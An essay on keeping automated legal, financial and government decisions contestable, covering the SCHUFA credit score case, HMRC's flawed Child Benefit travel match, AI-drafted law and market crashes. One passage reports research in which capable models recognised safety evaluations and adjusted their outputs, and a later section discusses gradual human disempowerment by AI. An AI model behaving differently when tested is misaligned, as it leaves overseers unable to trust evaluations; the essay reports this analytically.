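# Keeping automated legal, financial and government decisions open to challenge when people cannot understand them

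## What does it mean for people not to understand an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely determines, about a person or firm. Lenders use software to grant or refuse credit, benefit offices use it to select claims to suspend, and some American courts consult a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The *affected person* is the person or firm the decision is about. The *deciding body* is the agency, court, bank or company that uses the software and is responsible for the result. Affected persons often cannot find out how a decision came about, or can find out but still cannot understand it. Writers on the subject call this *opacity*, and officials, judges and engineers face it too.

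A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. It supplies its business customers with a score that estimates how likely someone is to pay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA what it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought false. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), records that SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. Verfassungsblog (2023) gives the score as 85.96. SCHUFA withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made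 the actual decisions. The German court hearing her complaint recognised that the lender could not explain the score either, because it had never had the factors or weights.

In 2023, Simon Pilbrow of Staines-upon-Thames, in Britain, took his family to Vienna for five days, flying from Heathrow and back. About two years later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments. It asked him to complete a 12-page form, The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports. The Home Office had matched HMRC's list of claimants against airline data to find people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Staff then opened enquiries into the matches, and opening an enquiry suspended payments immediately, according to the National Audit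 Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog. Although staff opened the enquiries, the match largely determined who lost their payments, because HMRC had dropped its main check for mistaken matches, a look at payroll records. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

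### What each kind of system lets people see

How much OQ or Pilbrow could have learned by inspecting the software depends on the type of software. In a system of hand-written rules, programmers turn each condition into code, and someone who reads code can follow any case from input to output. The Home Office match was close to this, because it used a simple test of whether someone had an apparent absence of at least 12 weeks. But reading the rule does not show whether the record it relies on is true. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a completed one, and the UK does not currently collect border control data on people leaving.

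Statistical models are built from past cases. Developers choose the model's general form, a learning algorithm and the data, and the algorithm then sets the numbers, called parameters, that turn an applicant's details into a result. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that developers therefore do not wholly determine how such a system solves its problem. How much a person can learn by inspecting a model varies considerably. SCHUFA's new score awards points on twelve criteria, according to the German consumer publication Biallo (2026), and SCHUFA intends customers to be able to see how the total is reached, although vzbv was still dealing with complaints about its transparency in June 2026. A large neural network has so many interacting parameters that a reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of them all.

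Even a fully understandable score describes a group. If 86 in 100 people with OQ's characteristics pay what they owe, her own perfect payment record does not prove the figure wrong. A different model that is just as accurate across all applicants might have scored her higher or lower. This is called *predictive multiplicity*, and it makes it hard to define the "correct" score for one person.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce more text like it. A deciding body can use one to summarise a file, draft a refusal letter or recommend an outcome. If an official asks for reasons, the model generates them in the same way as it generates the recommendation, and they may not describe the computation behind it. The official can check whether the stated reasons support the recommendation, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached it. Testing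 a model beforehand also has limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites work in which the most capable models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. An evaluator with every parameter and training log might still not know what such a model will do in use. That evidence comes from safety tests and does not show whether models that handle benefit files also behave differently when tested.

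### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and much of the later writing starts from her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale on which people reason. The distinction matters because each source calls for a different remedy.

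OQ faced secrecy, since SCHUFA knew the factors and would not tell her. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow" because it comes from power structures. Rost puts COMPAS, a program that American courts use in sentencing, in the same class, because any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if it were not protected as a trade secret. An order to disclose would solve most of the problem.

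Disclosure helps people much less when they lack the skill to use the information they receive. To address this, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent experts who advise the people affected. Hiring a lawyer may not be enough, since lawyers can also be unable to audit a system or make sense of raw audit data, as *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out.

The mismatch between a system's reasoning and human reasoning, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch", makes decisions hard for experts to understand too. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, who have its code, data and trained parameters, find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine to form a decision. As a remedy, *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes using a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate.

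The benefit case fits none of these three descriptions well. It needs a fourth, in which people can understand each part but not the whole, because of the number of parts and the way they interact. Rost calls this "complexity opacity" and gives the example of the American medicines regulator, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff could review any one of them, but reviewing them all strains the staff, and concentrating on the riskiest devices leaves the rest unexamined. Rost derives the category partly from Burrell's point about machine learning at scale, but it should be treated separately because it can arise without machine learning. People in Northern Ireland sometimes fly out from a local airport, return through the Republic of Ireland and come home across the land border. The flight record was accurate, the 12-week test was clear and everybody knows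 the border is open, but in combination these led to residents being marked as emigrants.

One may object that bureaucracies were hard to understand long before computers. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) reports the argument that human and bureaucratic decisions can be just as complex and mysterious as automated ones. Much of what went wrong at HMRC was ordinary administrative muddle, though software let it reach 23,794 claimants in about three months.

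### Understanding what, and by whom

Whether an automated system is opaque depends on the person trying to understand it. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps or facts one could cite to explain its output. Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, so Zednik asks which elements a person's role requires them to know. In a bank that scores loan applicants, the teller needs to know what format to use for a date of birth, and the back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant needs to know which factors counted in the decision. A regulator needs to be able to tell whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk,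 and the engineers need to know the system's internal variables.

People also differ in what they are trying to understand. It may be a single decision (why did my payment stop?), a system (how often does the match go wrong, and for whom?) or the rules that the system applies (who counts as resident?). Understanding one may help little with another. HMRC describes Child Benefit as "fairly simple", yet the residence test has exceptions for crown servants abroad and people protected by the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, among others. After a trial run in 2024, HMRC concluded that it needed more information to apply that agreement, so it wrote a form with over 70 standard questions and sent it to everyone on the list who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. A British family back from Vienna had to deal with the complexity of the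 law, which a full explanation of the matching software would not have reduced. *Machine Learning Could Make Government More Incomprehensible*, Martin Murillo's essay in The Regulatory Review, argues more generally that publishing source code and training data adds to the confusion if only a few insiders can understand the law that the software applies.

Understanding matters most for three groups: the affected person, the official or judge who reviews the decision, and the experts and legislators who answer for the system. In the loan case, SCHUFA's own specialists knew the factors and weights behind the score. The lender had the score, and OQ eventually got it too. She complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who declined in 2020 to make SCHUFA tell her more.

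In the benefit case, Pilbrow knew the fact that mattered, that he had come home, while HMRC was not certain of it. HMRC knew about the matching, but less than it supposed. The Home Office had searched five years of travel, although the trial run had covered only 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches had stayed about the same. A 12-month search in 2025 could not have found a holiday in 2023. Members of Parliament could see that the main fault was dropping key checks without knowing how passenger lists are matched to benefit rolls. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Select Committee, called this a "costly error".

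### Accounts of a decision and ways to change it

An *explanation* is an account of how or why a system produced its output. A *justification* is an account of why the decision is right under the rules that govern it, whatever process produced it. HMRC told Pilbrow that it had no record of his return, which was an explanation and, as far as anyone knows, a true one. It could not have justified the decision, because the rule concerns residence, and a five-day holiday does not end residence.

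*Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a different result next time, assuming the first decision was correct. A borrower who clears her arrears and waits for her SCHUFA points to rise is using recourse. Some authors use the word for any remedy. An *appeal* is a formal procedure in which someone other than the first decider examines a disputed decision and can replace it. Child Benefit claimants could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks again at its own decision, and they could also appeal. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that change. It is a poor guide to the *error rate*, the share of all decisions that are wrong. HMRC's procedure was to end the payments of people who did not respond, so an eligible parent who never wrote back would add to the error rate without affecting the overturn rate.

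*Human review* is a person's examination of a single automated decision, before or after it takes effect. During HMRC's trial run, experienced staff compared matches with payroll records before opening an enquiry, and that comparison alone removed 12% of the matches. Review is worth little if the reviewer approves cases with little scrutiny, and *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that more likely. *Human oversight* is supervision of a whole system by people able to correct, limit or stop it. HMRC used that power at the end of October 2025, when it stopped opening new enquiries. Until then, no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme. People can exercise this kind of oversight without understanding the system well. Rost notes that a regulator can order a system shut down without knowing its internal architecture.

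### Understanding a system and being able to challenge it

A decision is *contestable* if an affected person can challenge it as wrong and have it changed if it is. Researchers have proposed more formal definitions, but most share a practical core. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes contestability as access to the necessary information and a channel for requesting intervention, which is more than either explanation or justification provides. Understanding the system is therefore neither necessary for a successful challenge nor enough to make a challenge possible.

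In the autumn of 2025 HMRC began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without further documents. A mother could get her payments restored that way without ever having heard of passenger data or the 12-week test. She needed to know a fact about her own life and to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, argue that contestation becomes arbitrary without explainability, although they allow that outcomes alone can sometimes support a partial challenge. Their claim looks too strong when, as here, the affected person already knows the decisive fact. It is more convincing for a credit score, because a borrower who has never seen what went into her score can hardly say what is wrong with it.

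OQ, who had been refused a loan, complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had violated her rights by failing to explain the factors and weights behind her score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The 137-page decision concerns what SCHUFA must disclose. The lender was not a party, and the court was not asked whether it should have made the loan. An applicant who learns every weight in her score still needs someone at the bank who is required to reconsider the refusal.

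## Can law become unreadable to the people it binds, and does AI change that?

To say that a decision is wrong, the person affected has to know which rule it breaks, or find someone who does. That is possible only if the rules meet certain conditions, which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out in *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised in 1969). He treated law as an attempt to guide people's conduct by rules, and identified eight ways a lawmaker can fail at it. A lawmaker can decide each case afresh without general rules, keep the rules secret, apply them to past conduct, write them so that nobody can understand them, let them contradict one another, demand the impossible, change them too often for anyone to plan, or let officials enforce something other than what the rules say. In each case, a person who wants to obey cannot work out how. Fuller thought that a complete failure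 in any one of these ways left a country with no law at all, rather than with bad law.

HMRC's travel match failed on the last count because it enforced a flight-record test instead of the published residence rule, so a parent who fully understood the law could still have lost the money.

Fuller thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looked up the rules of their trade, because other people copy those who are better informed. His requirements can therefore be met in a society where hardly anyone reads statutes, as long as some people can read them and everyone else can reach those people. AI matters here if it changes either condition.

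### How much law there is

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measures how the federal statutes of the United States and Germany grew between 1994 and 2018. It represents each year's statutes as a network, linking chapters, sections and paragraphs to the parts inside them and sections to the other sections they cite, and counts the words, structural parts and cross-references. American statutes grew by 51%, from 14.0 million words to 21.2 million, and their cross-references by 53%. German statutes grew by 64%, from 4.5 million words to 7.4 million, and their cross-references by 81%.

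The law also includes regulations, which are more detailed rules that ministries and agencies write under powers that statutes give them. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) covers regulations as well as statutes and compares 1998 with 2019. The last column below counts references from one statute to another, or from one regulation to another.

| | Words in 1998 | Words in 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references |
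|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 159% |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 41% |

Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 880 days to finish the American total for 2019, which excludes court decisions and state law.

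Cross-references probably trouble a reader more than length does. Section 40 of the German Civil Code, which lists the standard rules that members of an association may change, consists almost entirely of section numbers, and a reader has to look up eight other sections to understand it. Still, Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references, because new references tend to point to sections that many others already cite, so a reader keeps returning to the same few places. However, their software undercounted references because it caught only those written in standard formats, and it missed many, especially in American regulations.

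Legislation grew fastest in social welfare and financial regulation, two fields where automated decisions are now common. Katz and colleagues attribute most of this growth to the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. Some of the added text therefore gave people new benefits, and shorter statutes would not necessarily have served them better.

Governments have also tried cutting laws by hand. Germany reduced its federal acts from over 1,800 in 2005 to about 1,550 in 2011. Its parliament passed eight clean-up statutes in 2006, and every count fell that year for both statutes and regulations. Then the text began growing again. Neither study goes beyond 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI drafting played no part in the growth they record.

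### Unread law and unreadable law

Most people cope with long rules by not reading them. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites research by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen that tracked 48,154 people shopping for software online. Only one or two in a thousand opened the licence terms. Some of the difficulty of reading legal language is avoidable, since Eric Martinez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson found that it comes more from bad writing than from specialised concepts.

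When the rules start to matter, people go to a lawyer, an accountant, a union or an advice charity. This works because the adviser can read the text, a second adviser can check the first, and a judge will hear the argument in the same language. AI could interfere with each of these. With AI, lawmakers could change rules faster than advisers can keep up. A rule, or the reasoning behind a ruling, could become too complicated for any adviser to follow. People might also get their advice from the same few models that the agency and the court use, which would make a second opinion less useful. But an AI helper might also make the law more readable than ever for people who could never afford a lawyer, by explaining it to them.

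### What governments do with AI drafting

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and issue legislation up to 70% faster, according to *AI-Generated Law*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. A government white paper followed in January 2026. The core of the plan is a live digital copy of the country's rules that would track changes as they happen, connect to enforcement and the courts, propose amendments and simulate their effects, according to *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* reports that AI is to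 assist and human judgement is to remain the final authority.

The system was still under development at that point. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports a speech by the secretary-general of the UAE cabinet, who said that the government had updated 90% of federal legislation. She described that revision as the groundwork for the AI system, so it is not evidence of what the system can do. Ten months later the system still seemed to be in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of 20 November, has her saying that the government is working to develop a system of "legislative intelligence", apparently the same one. In April 2026 the cabinet set a wider goal of having AI agents run half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*.

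A small AI-written law already exists in Brazil. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre voted unanimously that residents should not have to pay for a new water meter when someone steals the old one. Raconteur reports that Ramiro Rosário, who sponsored the bill, then revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it in seconds rather than the usual days. The councillors had not known this when they voted. Nothing suggests that they misunderstood the bill, but they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that a language model makes.

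Ohio has used AI mainly to remove text. The state began revising its administrative code with an AI tool in 2020, and Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, says the work eliminated 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation, a figure that Schneier on Security repeats as his claim. By comparison, federal regulations grew by about 1.9 million words in an average year between 1998 and 2019, based on the counts in the table above. Husted, now a US senator, has proposed using AI to revise federal law in the same way.

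Federal use is less advanced, or at least less visible. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a January 2026 ProPublica report that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI, but it names no federal rule that AI has drafted. In 2024, the Office of the Clerk of the House began using AI to speed up cost estimates for bills and to work out how new legislation relates to existing law. In all these places, people still vote on the text or sign it.

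### Whether cheap drafting makes law longer

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect AI to make statutes longer. They note that legislators already want more detail than their staff can easily write. They cite research on American laws passed between 1993 and 2014, which measured how precisely Congress specified the agencies and officials who would carry out a policy. Major laws were 65% more complex when the government was divided between the parties. Legislators who distrust the president have a reason to settle the details themselves and leave officials little discretion. The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason in June 2024, when it overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in what a statute left open.

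Until now, a shortage of drafters has limited how much of this detail legislators could put into law. State legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists. A language model removes much of the shortage. It can draft sections on subjects as different as harvesting machinery and street lighting, and write separate provisions for thousands of special cases. Some of these provisions would be what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes so small that a reader may miss them until they take effect.

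A commenter signing as Felix on the blog doubts that the extra text would add much. If a model faithfully applies a general principle to a thousand cases, the law could state the principle instead. If the model applies it badly, the law becomes worse rather than more sophisticated. This is a fair point about honest drafting, but a lobbyist wants a special case because it departs from the principle.

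Schneier on Security observes that drafting rarely holds up legislation, because people take much longer to bargain over a law's content. This undercuts the Emirati promise of speed. It is a weaker reply to the prediction that laws will get longer, since a bargain is often easier to strike when each party gets a clause, and drafting one now takes almost no effort.

The same tools can make law shorter and more precise. If a bill on insurance lists the same kinds of disaster in ten places and leaves one out in the eleventh, software can catch the omission. A mistake in just four words of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, put the cover of more than 7 million people at risk in 2015, until the Supreme Court excused it. Software can also search a whole legal code for obsolete provisions, as Ohio's did, faster than any team of clerks could.

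A word count doesn't show whether Ohio's code became easier to use. Deleting a definition can make a rule harder to apply, and a deleted provision may have protected somebody. AI can make law more complex or simpler, depending on whether legislators ask it for ten exceptions or a plain summary. The incentives that Schneier and Sanders describe favour longer laws, at least in American legislatures, while shortening them tends to take a deliberate campaign, as it did in Germany. Their prediction is plausible but untested. Running the network counts on statute books from 2023 onward would test it.

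### Contracts that models read better than people do

Contracts are rules that people nominally write for themselves, and one experiment compared how well human readers and language models understand them. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two American law professors, took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled. In one dispute, a performer is injured, the show is cancelled, and the booking agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the money unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose from four answers, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

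The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right 59% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%. Much of their accuracy came from knowing what such contracts usually say, because they still scored 68% when Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the title. The wording also mattered, because the models' answers changed accordingly when the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side.

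The models did worst where the parties had agreed to something unusual, getting about 60% of those cases right. They also failed in a way that no group of people did: in a dispute over surplus bottles that a manufacturer had made for a tea company, 84 runs correctly found that the company had to pay, but none of them picked the right price. The test is also limited because every hidden clause really existed. Where two parties never thought about an event, there is no clause to recover, so a high score on this test does not show that the model's answer is what they would have agreed to.

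Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties write a "Choice of Model" clause, which would name the language model used to settle what the contract means where it is silent or ambiguous. This could make a contract clearer for two companies with good lawyers, because both could run the model before signing, check how it resolves each gap, and write a different term if they dislike the answer. But a consumer who does not read the form is unlikely to run a model on it, so part of the bargain would consist of outputs the consumer has never seen. Arbel and Hoffman admit that it is odd to ask what people would have bargained for when nobody bargained or read. They still prefer a model to the main alternative, a survey of what consumers expect, because it costs less and a consumer could contest it more easily in court.

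Their proposal also conflicts with Fuller's requirement of stability. If a clause names a model but no version, they would have courts apply whatever version is current. The contract's meaning could then change after both sides had signed it, even if its wording stayed the same. Parties could prevent this by naming a version, but only if the company still offers that version when the dispute arises.

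Anyone relying on a model's answer in court would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so that the other side could run its own query on the same contract. This gives the other side a real but limited way to challenge the answer, because the models' mistakes were strongly correlated and a second model will often repeat the first one's error. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a panel of models gives replication rather than independent verification.

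### The argument that AI-made law could become alien

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. It gives law as one example, warning that it could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why governments serve their citizens: elections, and the need for people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices, where officials can use their judgement or refuse an order. In support, they point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. This is historical evidence of a tendency that institutions can outweigh, as they do in Norway, which is both oil-rich and democratic. Human staff don't always protect citizens either.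 Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by people have done abhorrent things. At HMRC, it was staff who opened the mistaken enquiries.

The next claim is that governments will hand this work to AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are doing so, and because software does not form its own power base. The Emirati target for AI agents and the Department of Transportation's plan are evidence that this has begun. One objection is that a government can delegate drafting and keep authority, as the Emirati white paper proposes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that politicians might still make the decisions in name while asking AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Porto Alegre is a very small example of a legislature approving text without knowing where it came from, but the claim that legislators will come to depend on AI for all three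 tasks is a forecast.

The prediction that AI systems would write rules to suit machines at the expense of human readers is the part of the argument most relevant to readability, but also the weakest. Older software needed rules in a rigid format, but a language model can read ordinary prose. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, the models did better than lawyers on contracts that people had written for people. If machines can already read human law, lawmakers have little reason to replace it. A milder version of the worry remains, because a drafter who expects a machine to do the reading has less reason to be brief.

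Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. Lobbyists already write parts of bills, and cheaper drafting would help them write more. Their opponents could use the same software to search for the loopholes lobbyists hide with it, but they would have to find them before the vote and get legislators to care. Which side gains more is unknown.

Their remaining premise is that failures spread from one institution to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money to influence policy, and the new policy can make it richer. Money already buys influence over legislation. But institutions that affect one another can also correct one another, as the auditors and members of Parliament did when they worked out what had gone wrong with the Child Benefit scheme. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that ability as well, but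 nobody can yet show that it will.

They conclude from this that citizens might be unable to follow the rules without AI assistance, and would therefore stop taking part in the legal system as independent people. But needing help does not necessarily mean losing independence. A defendant who cannot understand the law of evidence keeps her autonomy when she hires a barrister, because the barrister works for her, owes her duties and can be replaced. An AI helper would have to offer similar protections. The main danger is that it might not, which depends more on who controls the helper than on how hard the law is to read.

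### Rules that nobody can read or obey

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers what would happen to law if AI agents could outperform people at most intellectual work. Several of the scenarios he describes are failures from Fuller's list. All the scenarios are forecasts of what could happen.

AI systems could issue new rules so quickly that people cannot know what the law is on a given day. Legislatures have a simple defence, which is to set a later commencement date, so that a rule passed now applies from next year. But they will be under pressure not to use it, because a government that has paid for a system to propose amendments in real time will not want to wait a year to apply them.

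In another scenario, AI judges might reason in a form that no person could decipher, so nobody could extract a standard from their rulings. A legislature could require them to give reasons in ordinary language for every judgment, as courts already do. This would keep the rulings readable, but the written reasons might not be what produced the result. An appeal court could still check whether those reasons support the outcome under the law, as it does with human judges.

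Kolt also imagines laws that people can read but cannot obey. A very capable system might set a standard of care that required someone to watch for an unmanageable number of risks. Courts could gradually arrive at such a standard even if no legislature enacted it. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug operators supplied them at the time. A future court could reason in the same way about a business that had not bought an AI monitoring tool. Businesses could then meet the standard only with the tool, so a small firm's ability to obey the law would depend on the tool's price.

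The last of these scenarios involves rules that adjust themselves continuously. Kolt says something like this already happens in online communities of AI agents. Such rules would be neither general nor public, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power. That conclusion seems too sweeping. Many motorways have speed limits that change with the traffic, and drivers can obey them because a sign shows the current limit. If the system also records each limit it displays, a driver can dispute a fine afterwards. Kolt's objection is much stronger where the rule differs from person to person and nobody else can see what it was.

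Kolt thinks some changes could be for the better. AI might make law more consistent, which would help meet Fuller's requirement that rules not contradict one another. Kolt also notes that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, whose capabilities already exceed those of any individual, though its record with them is mixed. That experience is less reassuring about whether people will be able to understand the law, because corporations and governments have so far had to employ people who could explain their actions to a court.

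How much harm this would do depends on enforcement. People can live with rules they have never read partly because officials notice few breaches and let many of those go. AI agents could detect and punish even trivial breaches, and Kolt warns that people trying to challenge a law might be penalised before a court had heard them. Enforcement on that scale might also push legislators to repeal bad rules sooner, because many more voters would feel their effects. HMRC's travel match, whose test fits in one sentence, showed that enforcing rules at this volume does not require superintelligence.

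## How do automated financial systems outrun the people who run and use them?

Banks, brokers and exchanges also rely on software that people cannot always follow. Trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can watch. The rules on how much of their own money banks must put at risk depend on millions of estimates, and lenders refuse loans based on models they may be unable to explain. Yet exchanges can stop or undo a bad trade within hours, often before anyone knows what went wrong.

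### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 573 points, about 5.5%, in five minutes, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave these figures to Congress five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), but could not yet name a cause. The SEC and another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), eventually reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

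The fall began in Chicago, in the market for E-Minis, contracts that let investors bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. Markets were nervous about Greek debt that day, and offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than half their early-morning value. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in an earlier sale, which combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time.

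High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms use software that buys and sells very rapidly and keeps little of what it buys. They had built up about 3,300 contracts by 2:41 and sold some 2,000 of them over the next few minutes. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders traded contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The program used volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb, but much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

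At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares then collapsed too. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their software to pause after a large price move. Their staff now had to decide whether to restart it without knowing whether the prices were real or caused by a data fault, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of these firms stopped trading. Orders to sell at any price then reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a cent, which dealers had posted only because they had to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 pm most prices were back to normal.

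Regulators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the explanation, described the effort in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). The CFTC collected the E-Mini records in a few weeks because a single exchange held them all. Share records were spread across exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated team worked from June until mid-August to combine them. Other staff spent the summer interviewing trading firms, up to four a day. Even then, the SEC mostly studied shares minute by minute, because the people supplying the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the market to the millisecond.

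Berman rejected the popular claims that high-frequency traders had caused the crash or had steadied the market, because the evidence showed neither. He was more struck by how little the professionals had understood. A minute before Procter & Gamble's shares hit their low, they were trading 23% down, and buyers across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them. American prosecutors added to the regulators' account in 2015, when they charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

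The fund's 9% rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but nobody could follow in time how it affected thousands of other programs, each with its own rule, so publishing the fund's code that morning would not have revealed what was going to happen.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

A single firm can lose control of its own software just as quickly. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing system made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

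The old code, Power Peg, broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. When orders carrying the flag reached that server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

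Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit had no connection to the software sending the orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

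Programmers had written all of this code by hand, and Knight's engineers could have read any line of it, but they had no time to find the lines responsible while the losses mounted. The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the accident. An automatic spending limit could also have stopped it sooner, even if no one at Knight remembered Power Peg.

### Why exchanges can act before they know the cause

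The safeguard that paused trading in the E-Mini contract in 2010 reacted to the fall in price, regardless of whether a fund's program, a typing error or a war had caused it. The contract had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's Senate testimony (2010). During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gives sellers time to reconsider and buyers time to come forward.

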